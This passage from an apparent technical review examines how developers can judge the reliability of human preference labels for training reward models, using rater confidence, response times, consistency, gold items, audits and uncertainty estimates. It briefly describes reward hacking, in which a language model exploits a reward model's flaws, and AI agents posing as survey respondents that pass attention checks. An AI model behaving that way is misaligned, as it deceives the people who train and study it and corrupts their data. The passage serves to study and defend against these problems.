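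Evidence from actual preference labels is thin. The confidence filter in the RGPO experiments removed too few votes to show much either way.

Steyvers and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they simulated explanations that sounded as certain as the model's internal probability warranted, by keeping only the judgements where the two matched. Discrimination and calibration both improved. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, so people could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. This would still be useful for a preference dataset, because a rater who correctly says "I can't judge this" has identified an item to pass to someone else.

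### Response time

Asking raters how confident they are adds work, but recording when they click adds almost none. Psychologists have long found that people tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis use this pattern to train reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025).

They start from the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally begins at zero and drifts towards one response at a speed set by r, the difference between the two scores, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater chooses A when the tally reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. A higher threshold a represents a more cautious rater. These assumptions give two formulas:

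P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r, or a² if r = 0

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With a = ½, the first formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With a = 1, the two formulas give these values, with time in arbitrary units:

| A's lead over B | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
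| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Raters almost always choose A whether it leads by two points or three, so a developer would need hundreds of votes to tell the two cases apart. But the average decision time falls by almost a third when the lead grows from two points to three. If we score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time exactly equals A's lead, r.

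A dataset with one vote per pair has no averages to divide. The method therefore has to predict the average time for each pair from the rest of the data, and a bad prediction could distort the scores. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the danger by training the reward model to minimise

(Y − (T − t) · r̃ − r · t)²

where Y is the choice, T is the recorded time, t is the predicted average time, r̃ is a rough first estimate of the score difference, and r is the final estimate. The expression inside the brackets can also be written as Y − T · r̃ + t · (r̃ − r). In that form, t multiplies only the difference between the two estimates, so a small error in t has little effect when the first estimate is roughly right.

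For rewards that are a linear function of a response's features, the researchers prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true score differences, but only polynomially when response times are added. Their method also beat the standard loss in experiments, including one with a public dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated every response time with the drift-diffusion formulas. In the image experiment, they took scores from an existing reward model and used them to generate both the choices and the times. The results therefore show that the method works if people decide as the model assumes, but the experiments didn't test whether raters decide that way.

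Two other theoretical papers also use response times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) assumes only that the ratio of average choice to average response time follows some learnable function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a reward model cannot always adapt to a new rater from examples of that rater's choices alone, but that it can if response times are added and raters follow the drift-diffusion model.

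Reading time makes it harder to measure how long a rater takes to decide. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that, in language tasks, the time a person needs to take in the options may depend on the text. At 250 words a minute, someone comparing the 356-word and 53-word answers about the gold and silver necklaces would spend about 98 seconds reading. The developer would have to subtract that time accurately to get the decision time.

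Raters also differ in caution. A hasty rater with a threshold of 0.5 who compares two responses one point apart chooses the better one only 73% of the time. This rater takes 0.23 units of time on average, less than a careful rater takes when the lead is three points. A developer who assumed a threshold of 1 for everyone would estimate the hasty rater's preference at twice its true strength. The method therefore exaggerates the preferences of the least careful raters when thresholds differ. An unknown threshold that all raters share is harmless because it only rescales the scores.

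Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend using response times to flag unusually fast annotations for review. A two-second choice would count as a strong preference under one method and as possible carelessness under the other. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the response time alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Neither method helps when a rater quickly and sincerely prefers a confidently stated falsehood.

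### Asking the same rater twice

A rater's consistency limits how accurate they can be, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Suppose a rater makes random slips on 20% of comparisons. If they judge each pair twice, their two choices will conflict on 32% of pairs, as would the choices of two such raters. Conversely, a rater who repeats their own choice on 68% of pairs can be right at most 80% of the time if the two attempts are independent. They could be right much less often, since people can make the same mistake twice.

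In most preference datasets, no rater sees the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow some version of a consistency test. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), US-based raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores for single items, so the results apply to pairwise labels only by analogy.

The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They paired prompts whose similarity was above 0.9 in PRISM and above 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points.

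| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates aren't error rates, because someone who gives different scores to two different replies may be right both times. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check in the same paper used a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and found 54.9% of them inconsistent.

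The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a clearer problem, because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts and the researchers expected raters to score four of those pairs differently. In one of the four, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Raters gave these average harm scores of 28 and 51. A rater who noticed the difference between the prompts and scored them accordingly would add to the 35.7%.

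The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they test consistency much better. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. Two of the pairs show different kinds of instability. One asks how to find weaknesses in an app by taking its code apart. One version mentions a security researcher, and the other comes from someone studying security testing. 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49 because the shifts went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, as independent errors do. The other pair asks how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the two versions 100 and 0, and the group's averages were 80 and 65. Random error can't easily explain a 15-point gap between averages. Either the prompts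 aren't quite equivalent, or one wording made the danger harder for many raters to see.

### Why raters contradict themselves

To explain the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. For example, one rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases (32%) were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. When a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, one person scored the reply 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The last case was a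 real but unsettled opinion.

The sample is small, and the categories rest on the researchers' interpretation. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and offer this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But their procedure treated generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so a strong association was likely. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. For example, a rater with no opinion about greetings could score every one of them at 50 and never appear in the sample.

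The distinction still affects what a developer does next. The developer can drop an item about a greeting if the rater has no view on it. If the rater is torn between a response's balance and its evasiveness, asking about each quality separately may produce a stable answer.

### Inconsistent raters and harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes the verdicts that a group of raters reaches. For this they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

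inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores

If a rater's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets of the same number of their scores have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as scores picked at random.

Raters whose inconsistency ratio was below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetrical noise, because less consistent raters are also more permissive. If so, averaging in more of them would make content look safer.

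Another possible explanation is that prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. A strict rater might score every self-harm prompt between 90 and 100, which would give a low ratio. A rater who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions would spread the scores out and get a higher ratio and a lower average. The measure would then penalise distinctions that a safety developer might want. Repeated items don't have this problem, because the content is the same each time.

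The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Their main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbers in the paper's appendix. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the reported 18.6% is this sum, removing the inconsistent raters flips the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

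Even 11% is enough to matter for a safety dataset, but the study had no reference judgements of harm, so it can't establish whether the flipped verdicts were corrections. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would produce a better one.

The researchers tested whether a developer could screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Inconsistency depended more on the harm theme than on the rater. In their statistical model, differences between themes accounted for a variance of 0.036 in the ratio, compared with 0.008 for differences between raters. This suggests flagging themes on which many raters are inconsistent before flagging individual raters, although some themes may also have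 more varied prompts than others.

Checking for inconsistency is cheap if the developer plans for it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters don't rely on memory. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

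### The rater who never wavers

A rater might believe that "helpful" means "informative". A user writes that their father has died and asks how to get through the week. One response offers comfort and one practical suggestion, and the other lists eleven facts about grief. The rater chooses the list, and would choose it again if the pair came back a month later, if the responses were swapped, or if the prompt were reworded. The rater also gives similar answers on similar questions, feels confident, and probably decides quickly.

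A rater who misunderstands which quality to judge, in the same way every time, scores high on every consistency check, because these checks compare the rater's answers only with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such a rater does have a genuine preference, but about a different quality from the one the developer wanted to measure.

Filtering on consistency can make the problem worse. Suppose six of ten raters understand the instruction but occasionally slip, and the other four misread it and never slip. On the question about grief, the correct reading gets most of the votes. If a developer removes the three least consistent raters, only three of those who understood the instruction remain, and the misreading wins by four votes to three.

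To find this kind of error, a developer has to look beyond the rater's own record. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest differential item functioning, a technique from educational testing. It compares groups of people who respond alike overall and looks for items on which they diverge, which may mean that the groups understand those items differently. The technique works only if some raters read the instruction correctly. A more direct method is to interview 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgements. If several say they counted the facts in each response, the developer can rewrite the question, for instance by asking for separate ratings of accuracy and emotional support.

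### Expertise depends on the question

A rater's knowledge of the subject may be a better guide than confidence or consistency, but it is hard to measure, and people's opinions of their own knowledge are a poor substitute. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on questions in each of ten subjects. Those who expected to get more than half right were hardly better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUC 0.600 compared with 0.579). The difference was not statistically convincing, and the results for PaLM 2 were similar.

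Participants also did badly when they trusted their own knowledge over the model's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Few of these people had specialised training, so the result is weak evidence about real experts. It does show that a developer can't find the experts by asking people whether they are good at a subject.

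Even experts have expertise only in some areas. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) observe that the reliability of feedback depends both on who gives it and on how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task. The leading RLHF algorithms of the time treated all feedback as if it came from the same source. Daniels-Koch and Freedman formalised the problem, added it to an existing RLHF benchmark, and explored ways to choose which questions to ask which teacher.

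Estimating a separate accuracy for each rater, as Dawid-Skene does, doesn't account for how a rater's accuracy varies by subject. Imagine a programmer who is right on 95% of coding questions and 55% of medical ones, and a nurse for whom the figures are reversed. If they answer equal numbers of each, both have an overall accuracy of 75%. When they disagree on a medical question, a method that uses overall accuracy gives each response a 50% chance of being better. A method that uses accuracy on medical questions gives odds of (0.95 × 0.45) to (0.05 × 0.55), or about 15.5 to 1, in favour of the nurse's choice.

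Estimating a rater's accuracy separately for each subject takes more data. With 20 medical questions whose answers are known, an observed accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about nine points, so the developer can barely distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one. Covering ten subjects with the same precision would take 200 questions with known answers per rater.

### Credentials or measured accuracy?

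Credentials such as a medical degree can help a developer judge a new rater who has labelled little or nothing. But a medical degree certifies knowledge of medicine, and the rater's task is to compare two responses according to the developer's instructions. A doctor can misinterpret "helpful" as easily as anyone else, or skim the longer response when tired. In 2022, OpenAI screened its labellers with a test of the labelling task itself, which can catch such problems.

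MultiPref includes votes from both ordinary raters and subject experts, but it has no reference judgements, so it can't be used to test which group is more accurate. Higher agreement among the experts could mean that they are more accurate, or that they share a professional taste for technical detail. Experts also don't always agree more, as the mental health specialists showed.

A sensible compromise is to base the first estimate of a rater's accuracy on credentials, then update it with test results. Suppose a developer expects cardiologists to get 85% of heart questions right, and counts that expectation as 20 answers, 17 of them correct. If a new cardiologist then gets 12 of 20 test questions right, the combined estimate is (17 + 12) / 40, or about 73%. After 200 test questions with 120 right, the estimate is (17 + 120) / 220, or about 62%. This is close to the measured accuracy of 60%,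 because the credentials now have little effect on the estimate.

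## What can audit items with known answers catch?

Disagreement, low confidence and inconsistency are indirect signs that a label may be wrong. An audit is more direct because it compares raters' labels with answers the developer already trusts. But someone has to supply those answers, which is much easier for some items than for others.

### Attention checks, gold items and expert re-labelling

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it should get right, such as a choice between a sensible reply and scrambled text. A rater who fails it probably wasn't reading, but passing it doesn't show that the rater knows enough to judge harder items.

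A gold item looks like ordinary work, but the developer knows the answer, so it can measure skill as well as attention. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings of Crowdflower, a labelling platform of the time. New workers took a quiz of ten gold items, and every later page of ten tasks contained one more. To remain trusted, workers had to judge at least four gold items and get 70% of them right.

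Ten audit items give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. If the items are two-way comparisons and the pass mark is seven, a rater who guesses has a 17% chance of passing, and a rater whose true accuracy is 80% has a 12% chance of failing. With 20 items and a pass mark of 14, these chances fall to 6% and 9%.

Each gold item adds cost because the developer pays raters for an answer it already has. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) compared several schedules. One used a gold item for every four ordinary tasks, or a fifth of the work. Another put many gold items among the first 50 questions, then dropped to one for every 19 ordinary tasks, or a twentieth of the work. The researchers openly marked the gold items so that workers could learn from them.

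In expert re-labelling, the developer picks labels at random after the raters have finished and asks a better informed judge to label the same items. This measures the error rate of the whole dataset, including hard items for which nobody had prepared an answer. It takes more expert time than the other methods.

### Amazon's three checks

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2025) tested whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. To get dependable human scores for comparison, they combined attention checks, removal of careless raters and expert re-labelling. Three raters from an in-house team scored each of 5,364 responses on six qualities. They scored single responses rather than pairs, and the scores were for evaluation rather than training, but the same checks would work on preference labels.

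The researchers spoiled responses to use as attention checks by attaching them to the wrong prompt, reversing the word order in every sentence, or deleting up to a third of the characters. They removed raters who failed repeatedly and had other people redo their work. Accuracy on the checks in the final dataset was over 97%, but this doesn't show how many raters were careless at the start, because it excludes the ones who were removed.

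A separate team with more expertise and training then re-scored a random subset of 210 responses, three times each. The researchers counted an original rating as accurate if it fell anywhere between the experts' lowest and highest scores:

| Quality | Ratings within the experts' range | Correlation between the two teams' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 |
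| Logical correctness | 92% | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness to the input | 92% | 0.21 |
| Logical robustness | 95% | 0.23 |
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 |
| Average | 91% | 0.33 |

Spiliopoulou and colleagues took the 91% as evidence that the raters understood the guidelines about as well as the experts. The correlations support this less strongly, and they tend to be lowest where accuracy is highest. Scores in this dataset were heavily skewed towards the top. If 95% of responses deserve full marks for conciseness, a rater who gives every response full marks is 95% accurate but misses every wordy answer. The experts' range is also a lenient standard, since it is widest on the items they disagreed about most.

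Correlation is hard to estimate when scores barely vary, so the low correlations don't prove that the raters missed the flaws. A developer would want to know what share of the flawed responses the raters caught. If 5% were flawed, the 210 audited items would include only about ten flawed responses.

### How many items to audit

Suppose experts re-label 300 randomly chosen items and agree with every original label. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. An audit of n items that finds no errors gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the error rate.

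That limit applies only to the dataset as a whole. Suppose 1% of the items are questions about drug interactions. The audit will include about three of them, and there is a 5% chance it will include none. If raters get half of the drug questions wrong and everything else right, the audit will find no errors 22% of the time. Three correct drug labels would rule out only error rates above 63% on such questions. A developer could report an overall error rate below 1% while raters were wrong on most of the drug questions.

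In stratified sampling, the developer decides in advance how many items to audit from each region. Suppose they audit 100 drug labels and find 60 errors, then audit 200 of the other labels and find 10. To estimate the overall error rate, they weight each region by its share of the data:

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.55%

Dividing all 70 errors by all 300 items would give 23%, because the audit deliberately overrepresents the drug questions.

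Stratifying raises the standard error of the overall estimate only slightly here, from about 1.3 percentage points to 1.5. For the drug questions, it lowers the standard error from 28 points, with three items, to 5 points, with 100. Covering many regions takes more audits. To put a 1% upper limit on the error rate in each of 50 regions, the developer would need 300 clean audits per region, or 15,000 in total.

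The developer also has to know which regions to separate. If drug interactions are a small part of a region called "health", the same problem recurs within that region. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend stratifying by the quality being judged and by whether the judge and the response come from the same model family, because their analysis showed that bias varied with both. A developer who hasn't yet found such a pattern can't design the audit around it.

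### A few trusted ratings among many bad raters

A small audit can do more if the developer also uses patterns of agreement among raters. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that this combination can work even when most raters are unreliable and collude.

In their setting, n raters score n items, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, but nobody knows which ones. The developer wants to pick out the best fraction β of the items, and personally judges a small random sample. With at least 99% probability, the method finds a set of that size whose average quality is within ε of the best possible set, provided that the amounts of work are at least some constant times

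ratings per rater: 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

trusted ratings by the developer: log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²)

Neither expression contains n. The developer's share of the work stays the same whether there are ten thousand items or ten million.

The method depends on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best, so that they form a large group with similar opinions. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer compares each group's opinions with the trusted ratings and keeps the group that matches best. In practice, any two raters will have scored almost none of the same items, so the method first estimates the missing scores. It looks for a table of opinions that fits the recorded scores and has only a few distinct patterns.

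Without any trusted ratings, a developer cannot identify the reliable raters once they are a minority. Dishonest raters could rate as reliable ones do but with the items shuffled, praising item 12 where a reliable rater would praise item 7. Both groups would be equally consistent, so the developer could tell them apart only by personally judging some items. Dawid-Skene cannot tell them apart because it uses no trusted ratings.

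The guarantee assumes that reliable raters rank items in approximately the same order as the developer would, apart from random errors, and that their errors are independent. The other raters may do anything. The method can therefore work even when 80% of raters share a misconception, if the other 20% don't. If all raters share it, there are no reliable raters for the method to find on the affected items.

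Its practical use is limited because it requires a very large number of ratings and guarantees only average quality. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the expressions come to 12.5 million ratings per rater and about 6,200 trusted ratings from the developer, before multiplying by the constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, but that the developer's is close to the minimum. If items are simply good or bad and ε is 0.05, one in 20 of the chosen items could be bad even when a perfect selection would contain only good ones, and the bad items could all be about one topic, such as drug interactions.

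### Raters who recognise the test

Gold items measure a rater's usual accuracy only if the rater treats them like any other item. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who share information can often recognise gold items, because gold sets are small and their items recur. If a rater who recognises them is 95% accurate on them but 75% accurate on everything else, the audit would overstate the rater's usual accuracy by 20 points.

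*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found however that workers who knew which items were probably gold spent more time on those items without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. A developer can't count on this, but a larger gold set with fewer repeats makes recognition harder. Having experts re-label finished work avoids the problem, because nobody knows in advance which labels they will check. Steinhardt and colleagues also have the developer judge items only after all the raters have finished.

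A newer problem is that the rater may not be a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person would and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Researchers designed such checks to catch people who don't read the question, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, but language models read every question.

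Estimates of how often this happens vary by platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. Only five of the tests separated the two groups well, and the attention check was not one of them. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one, which was not significantly different from the rate on Prolific.

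A preprint funded by Prolific gives lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. In both studies, Mechanical Turk was much worse than the alternatives.

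People who consult a chatbot while doing the work themselves are harder to detect than AI agents that complete whole surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question.

All of this evidence comes from surveys, and preference labelling could be easier to automate without being detected. The most effective test in the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues examined how people typed, and a rater who only clicks on the better response types nothing. Gold items may not help, since a capable model can answer many clear-cut questions correctly. The developer would then train on a model's preferences while believing they were a person's.

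### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key makes good raters look worse. If a rater's accuracy on two-way choices is a, and a share e of the keys are wrong for unrelated reasons, the rater's measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the answer keys are wrong, a rater who is right 90% of the time scores 74% and one who is right 60% of the time scores 56%, so the real gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. The problem is worse if raters share a misconception with whoever wrote the key, because they pass and a rater who knows better fails.

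Published error rates for gold items are hard to find. AI benchmarks provide related evidence because they also consist of questions with supposedly known answers, although they test models and not raters. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch fixed 135 and removed 12.

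OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, where models modify real software projects and automated tests check the result. An automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete solutions. A faulty answer key for raters could likewise fail careful people or pass careless ones.

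OpenAI gave the deeper review only to flagged tasks, so its audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some of the difference between the two audits' results may come from how strictly each defined a broken task.

A random sample gives a firmer estimate of the share of faulty tasks. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found 68 faulty (34%). That puts the rate for all 1,534 tasks at roughly 27% to 41%. The benchmark's maintainers had meanwhile made their own corrections but left 47 of the 68 unchanged.

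These benchmarks are far harder than typical gold items, so their error rates don't carry over directly. But a developer writing gold items for advanced mathematics or programming would need similar questions and could make similar mistakes. When most raters fail a gold item, either the answer key is wrong or the raters share a mistake. Someone has to recheck the question, because deleting it on the assumption that the key is wrong could discard the best evidence of a shared mistake.

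### The questions that make good gold items

Developers pick gold items whose answers they can be sure of. Checco and colleagues list "objective, non-ambiguous true answers" among the requirements, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select preference questions whose answers are highly certain. This is a sensible way to check whether raters are trying, and it is fairer to them, but it leaves out many of the questions raters are most likely to get wrong.

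Suppose raters are right on 98% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, and 30% of the dataset is hard. Their overall accuracy is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%. If all the gold items are easy, the developer will measure 98% accuracy and expect 2% of labels to be wrong, but more than 13% are. Adding more easy gold items would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

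The example about the dog's Christmas present would make a good gold item, since almost anyone who reads both replies can see which is better. The fluent answer that recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes for the wrong problem would be more revealing, but only if the person writing the gold items knows the mathematics. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that gold sets don't make sense for open-ended work such as translating a paragraph, where several answers can be equally good.

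Developers can make harder gold items by planting flaws in correct answers. For example, a developer can change the dose in a correct answer about a medicine, then ask raters to choose between the two versions. The developer knows which version is correct, however hard the change is to spot. The attention checks at Amazon worked the same way, but the damage was obvious. However, planted flaws only test whether raters catch the mistakes that someone thought to plant, and an altered dose may be easier to notice than a mistake that a language model makes in fluent, plausible prose.

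Re-labelling a random sample doesn't depend on guessing where raters fail, so it can reveal kinds of error that the developer hadn't considered. It works only where experts can agree on a verdict. It finds errors only in the sampled items, but a developer can use those items to train a model that predicts errors in the rest.

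## Can out-of-distribution detection find cases that raters judge badly?

Experts can only audit a sample, so developers would like a flag that works without them. Out-of-distribution detection compares a new input with a model's training data and flags it if the two look very different. Developers mostly use it because reward models give unreliable scores to unfamiliar responses. It is tempting to use the same flag for raters' mistakes, since strange cases seem likely to be hard for everyone. But whether an input is unlike the reward model's training data is a separate question from whether raters can judge it, and all four combinations occur:

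| | Raters can judge it | Raters can't judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | The dog's Christmas present | A tidy answer about a common medicine, with the wrong dose |
| Unlike the training data | A pancake recipe written as a sea shanty | A proof in a branch of mathematics that the dataset never covers |

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag cases in the bottom row, but a developer looking for wrong labels needs the cases in the right-hand column. Only the proof is in both. The medicine answer is the hardest to detect because it resembles thousands of good answers in the training data. If raters have often approved such answers, the reward model will probably score this one highly too.

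If most hard cases look familiar, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs will find few wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are unfamiliar, and raters can't properly judge 30 of those and 150 of the familiar ones. If they mislabel 60% of the pairs they can't properly judge and 10% of the rest, there are 190 wrong labels. Flagging all 100 unfamiliar pairs catches 25 of them (25% precision, 13% recall), while flagging 100 pairs at random would catch 19 on average.

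### Distance from the training data

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. To measure how unusual a new text is, a developer runs the training examples through the model, records the activations at one layer, and calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text with activations z is then

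d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If there are only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, a text 3 above average on only the first has a distance of 1, while a text 3 above average on only the second has a distance of 6. If the two numbers instead usually rise together, a text with one high and the other low has a large distance, even if neither value is unusual by itself.

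In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic used out-of-distribution detection to recognise harmful requests by their distance from the helpfulness data. A modified distance separated harmful requests from those in the helpfulness data better than the standard one, at every layer and model size the researchers tested. They also tried training a classifier with a few harmful examples, copied many times to balance the helpful ones.

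These experiments detected a change of subject, which doesn't necessarily make raters less accurate. Most people can tell that a request for help with a burglary is harmful, even if such requests are rare in the helpfulness data.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the distance to reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's flaws. The researchers measured how far each model's responses after RLHF were from its responses before RLHF, across three language models and 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to identify the hacked responses, so this comparison can't show whether the distance reveals flaws that GPT-4 also misses.

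### Spread across several reward models

Another approach is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same preferences but with different random seeds or different portions of the data, and see whether their scores agree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the scores as its out-of-distribution signal. If five reward models score one response 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the standard deviation is 0.14. If they score another −0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.5 and 4.0, it is 1.64. Both responses average 2.0, but the second average is much less dependable.

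The scores need a common zero point before this works. Preference labels only determine the difference between two scores, so one reward model could add three points to the score of every response to a prompt without changing any ranking. The spread between models would then be large even if they agreed on how the responses compare. A common solution is to add a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero.

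Training several large models takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo dropout uses less by running one model several times with random parts switched off and measuring the spread of the results.

### Bayesian estimates and what they leave out

A Bayesian method treats the reward model's settings as uncertain and calculates how far the data narrow them down. In the simplest version described in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, the score is a weighted sum of the activations z, and its uncertainty is

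u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, the sum runs over all pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the uncertainty before any data arrive. Suppose z has two features, one for mentioning a dose and one for rhyming. In each of 100 training pairs, only one of the two responses mentions a dose, and in one other pair, only one of the two rhymes. With λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.10 for a response that only mentions a dose and 0.71 for one that only rhymes.

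H doesn't depend on which response the rater chose. Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ changes the sign of both brackets, and the two changes cancel. If raters had picked the wrong dose in all 100 pairs, the score would change but the uncertainty would still be 0.10. This version of the method measures how many relevant comparisons the reward model was trained on, and wrong labels count as much as correct ones.

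Epistemic uncertainty comes from scarce data and shrinks as more data arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real variation in the labels, so collecting more of them doesn't remove it. If four raters split evenly over two responses, the estimated preference of 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points. If 400 raters split evenly, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, but the next rater is still about equally likely to choose either response. Distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores, is designed to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

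When most raters make the same error, both kinds of uncertainty can be low. If 380 of 400 raters choose the answer with the wrong dose, there is plenty of data and little disagreement. A reward model with high confidence is then correctly predicting what raters will choose.

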